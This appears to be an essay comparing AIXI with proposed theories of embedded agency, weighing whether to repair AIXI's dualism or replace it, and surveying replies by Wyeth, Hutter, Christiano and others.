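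Demski and Garrabrant don't fit neatly into the table. They call AIXI "a bit of a foil" but also an inspiration, because it makes them feel that they really understand how Alexei works, and they want to understand Emmy equally well. This makes AIXI a standard of clarity, but it doesn't imply that a theory of Emmy will contain any of AIXI's parts.

In 2020 Ngo went further, arguing that scaling down an incoherent starting point would not achieve much, so if AIXI is not worth studying, its computable version, AIXItl, probably isn't either. He said he knew almost nothing about AIXItl, however. Demski did not want to defend AIXItl, but he thought that AIXI's use of program length to measure simplicity was a very fruitful idea, and that logical induction was a better way to scale down the same kind of idealisation. He expected to keep disagreeing with Ngo about this.

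Demski has the better of this exchange, because Ngo's inference is too quick even if his premise is true. Early users of calculus divided by infinitely small quantities and then treated them as zero, which made no sense as they explained it, but mathematicians later found an exact theory that kept most of their results. An incoherent idea can be a good place to start if the results people get from it don't depend on the incoherent part. The useful test for AIXI is therefore which of its parts still work in a theory of embedded agents. (Ngo has since changed his mind about much of this.)

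### Hutter's view that dualism does little harm

Hutter doubts the problem needs much of a solution. Wyeth reports that Hutter has always insisted AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head, because people historically believed in a soul separate from the body and mostly got along fine. The two argued about this for some time before they found that they had been using different definitions of what AIXI does after actions it would not have chosen.

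Critics replied that people protect their bodies because injuries hurt. People who cannot feel pain may blind themselves, jump off roofs to impress friends, or walk on damaged feet until they need an amputation. Wyeth answered that designers can give a robot pain too, by lowering its reward when sensors detect damage. Someone objected that it would be hard to explain to AIXI what its body is. Wyeth said that the designers need only decide where to put the sensors. The objector accepted this, and added that AIXI can receive such a signal long before it knows what the signal means.

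That may well protect the vacuum robot, but it doesn't change the theory, since it is the designers, not AIXI, who know that the computer in the corner matters. The comparison with human dualists is also weaker than it looks, because people who believed in souls still knew that wine or a blow to the head could change what a man decided to do, whereas standard AIXI has no hypothesis in which anything changes how it chooses. Wyeth concedes that conscious belief may be the wrong level at which to compare people with AIXI.

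### Wyeth's replies to the critics

Wyeth collected his answers in an essay now titled *responses to all criticisms of aixi*. He first called it "Rebuttals for ~all criticisms of AIXI", a title he now considers "a drastic overstatement". He now thinks many of the criticisms are roughly correct but not formal enough. He accepts that AIXI is a dualist but suspects that some "embarrassingly small modification" could overcome the problem or at least patch it. He also notes that the standard training of large language models doesn't address embeddedness, though many people expect agents based on them to become AGI. This is a fair reply to anyone who says only a solution to embeddedness can produce a capable machine. But it doesn't favour AIXI over other theories, because it suggests engineers may not need any of them.

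One objection Wyeth answers comes from Paul Christiano, a co-author of the work on reflective oracles. Christiano argued that a physical AIXI would learn physics and conclude that its computer, not its choice, moves its wheels. Its options would then seem to matter only under wild hypotheses, and it would act erratically. Wyeth replies that this conclusion should cancel out when the robot compares its options. If the robot gives probability 0.9 to a world in which it will collect 3 grams whatever it chooses, that world adds 2.7 grams to the value of every option, so the choice depends only on the remaining 0.1. But Christiano was worried about which hypotheses make up that 0.1. If physics has displaced the ordinary hypotheses in which the robot's choices matter, the choice may depend only on strange ones.

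Wyeth's other reply is stronger. AIXI's hypotheses receive its actions as a free input, so the explanation that the wheels follow this input is always simpler than one that works through the physics of the computer. An agent that has to explain its own actions, as joint AIXI does, loses the protection that dualism gives AIXI here, and may again have only strange hypotheses about the actions it doesn't expect to take. A repair that removes the dualism must also deal with this problem.

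Soares objected that AIXI could not bargain with someone able to read its code, because it has no concept of the environment having access to that code. Wyeth thinks such situations almost never occur, and he considers it far-fetched even that an agent would avoid heavy computation to keep itself cool. He compares the bargain to a doctor who will treat a patient only if a brain scan shows a certain pattern. Most people would fail, because they can't control individual neurons and can at best direct their attention. He suggests that a practical version of AIXI could also direct its attention if an inner program chose which calculations an outer program makes and observed the results, so that thoughts became another kind of action and percept.

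This proposal would help the robot whose thermostat cuts the power, since the inner program could choose a way of planning its route that produces less heat. But the inner program also produces heat, and the proposal doesn't represent that heat. Wyeth expects further levels of thinking about thinking to become useless quickly, which seems plausible for heat. But heat is less exotic than he implies, since laptops slow down when they get hot.

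His answer to Newcomb's problem is more doubtful, and he put a question mark after it. If the predictor works by running a copy of the agent, a causal agent can't be sure it isn't the copy. If it thinks there is a one-half chance that it is, then taking only the opaque box has a one-half chance of causing $1,000,000 to appear for the original, while taking both boxes has a one-half chance of gaining an extra $1,000. This argument works for an agent that wants the original to be rich. But AIXI maximises its own rewards, and a copy that the predictor switches off after the test gains nothing from the original's money.

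One reader of the essay argued that AIXI can't serve as a guide to computable agents without extra theorems, because a proof about one approximation need not hold for another. Wyeth agreed that this was a good point and said he should address it. Another reader thought that AIXI comes closest to treating the subject cleanly but may be missing something basic. This reader thought embeddedness is odd mainly because limited calculations carry information about the world, and much less because agents might share source code.

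### The theories side by side

| Theory | Exact condition | Can an agent inside its world meet it? | What someone must choose | Line between agent and world that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Highest expected reward under the universal prior | No | Universal machine, rewards, lifetime | Fixed channels, and a policy that nothing can alter |
| Bounded optimality | Highest expected utility of any program the machine can run | Yes | Machine, environments and their probabilities, utility | Only actions and their timing affect the world |
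| Space-time embedded intelligence (Orseau and Ring) | Highest expected utility of any initial string up to a set length | Yes | Designer's beliefs, utility, time weights, length | A reserved space at the start, and a designer outside |
| AIXI with a reflective oracle | Highest expected reward over programs that use the oracle | Yes, if the world contains the oracle | Prior and oracle | Fixed channels |
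| Embedded Bayes-optimal agent | Best response to its own predictions about universes | Yes, if the world contains the oracle or inductor | Prior, and oracle or inductor | History divided into actions and percepts |
| Logical induction | No efficient trader exploits the prices | Yes, with ever-growing resources | Axioms, order of proofs, traders | Proofs arrive from outside, and the program never changes |
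| Bounded inductive rationality | No lasting overestimates, and every hypothesis covered | Yes, with ever-growing resources | Hypotheses, allowances, timing of tests | A given list of options, and accounts that nothing can alter |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Lowest worst-case loss | Programs can be scored, but nobody has proved that they learn | Prior, loss, version of the bridge transform | A given program with its inputs and actions |

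A repair might keep AIXI's three main parts: the universal prior, planning by expected value, and the channels for actions and percepts. Wyeth's version that recomputes its past actions keeps all three and drops only the assumption that the action channel is reliable. AIXI with a reflective oracle keeps the planning and the channels. Its prior still gives simple programs more weight, but those programs can consult the oracle. Joint AIXI and the embedded Bayes-optimal agent extend the prior to the agent's own actions. They still plan by expected value, but now treat the action as evidence, and they still receive history as alternating actions and percepts.

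Orseau and Ring removed the channels, but then only the designer maximises expected value. Infra-Bayesian physicalism uses hypotheses without percepts and replaces expected value with the worst case, while still favouring simple hypotheses. Logical induction has neither planning nor channels, though its limiting prices predict about as well as the universal prior. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* keeps AIXI's idea of an environment that can run any computation, but not its unlimited agent. Its agents are simulations that occupy a finite part of the environment's state, so the environment always has more capacity than they do.

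The channels are the part of AIXI most closely tied to its dualism, yet every repair that lets the agent itself plan by expected value keeps them in some form. Researchers may not have found a way to remove them yet, or planning may need some such division between agent and environment. Wyeth and Hutter think Orseau and Ring's theory, which has no such division, seems to capture every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

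### What should change a fair-minded person's view

One good reason to prefer repair is that AIXI with a reflective oracle is in one respect closer to a real computer than AIXI itself. Wyeth and Hutter point out that it has an anytime algorithm, a program that can be stopped at any moment for a provisional answer and that approaches the right answer if left running. Nobody has shown that exact AIXI has one. The repair therefore solves a second problem that it was not designed for, which makes it look less like a patch.

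The strongest reason to replace AIXI rather than repair it would be a proof that the grain of truth is fragile, meaning that a small error in the hypothesis class could ruin the agent's predictions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* says that any practical approximation of its agents will probably lack a grain of truth, and it does not settle whether the benefits would then fade gradually or disappear suddenly. If small errors could ruin the predictions, the repaired ideal would be no guide to any machine that people can build. In a discussion of coalitional agents, one participant became less confident that embedded agents in our universe ever have a grain of truth, and more convinced that Bayesianism is not a complete theory of intelligence.

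The repair also makes one old problem worse. Leike and Hutter showed that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI from ever exploring. Wyeth thinks an agent can reasonably avoid what it believes is too risky, and says that engineers can correct its beliefs by giving it suitable data. But for an embedded agent, merely leaving the strip by the door can count as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs of this kind make that policy the agent's best response. The random exploration that Leike and colleagues used against such beliefs can also disable the agent.

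Another test is whether the theory can describe self-improvement. Wyeth agrees with Soares that AIXI can't, since it assumes that it will always be AIXI, and he and Hutter don't know how the version with a reflective oracle would handle it. One commenter suggested that an approximation of AIXI might predict what happens if it loses half its computer, because it can model something weaker than itself, but could not predict what it would do with ten times the computing power. A proof that no variant of AIXI can predict its own behavior with more computing power would be a strong argument for starting from a different theory. Wyeth would welcome a proof that direct approximations of AIXI can't improve themselves, because he wants to delay machines that can.

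A principle that picks out one universal machine and one oracle would be evidence that AIXI's dualism can be repaired, since the sceptic's best argument against the repaired theory is now the number of equally valid versions. Experiments could also provide evidence. Engineers could interfere harmlessly with the computer running a small approximation of AIXI, as Wyeth proposes, and then see whether the agent avoids serious damage that it has never experienced. If such agents reliably learned to do this without pain sensors, Hutter's confidence would have much better support than it gets from the history of belief in souls. Continued failure to prove that infra-Bayesian physicalist agents can learn would also favour repair, but less strongly, because few people have tried to prove it.

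Agreement between independent theories would be better evidence still. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, proposes an agent that takes its own actions as evidence and uses a reflective oracle to predict actions and percepts together. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* independently develops the same basic idea. However, both started from AIXI and reflective oracles, so their agreement shows only that the idea is a natural next step. A theorem that Kosoy's physicalist agent and an embedded AIXI choose the same actions whenever both have a grain of truth would be much stronger evidence, because Kosoy started from different assumptions. If the two agents provably disagreed in simple worlds where each met its own standard, a realist would have to say which of them is wrong.
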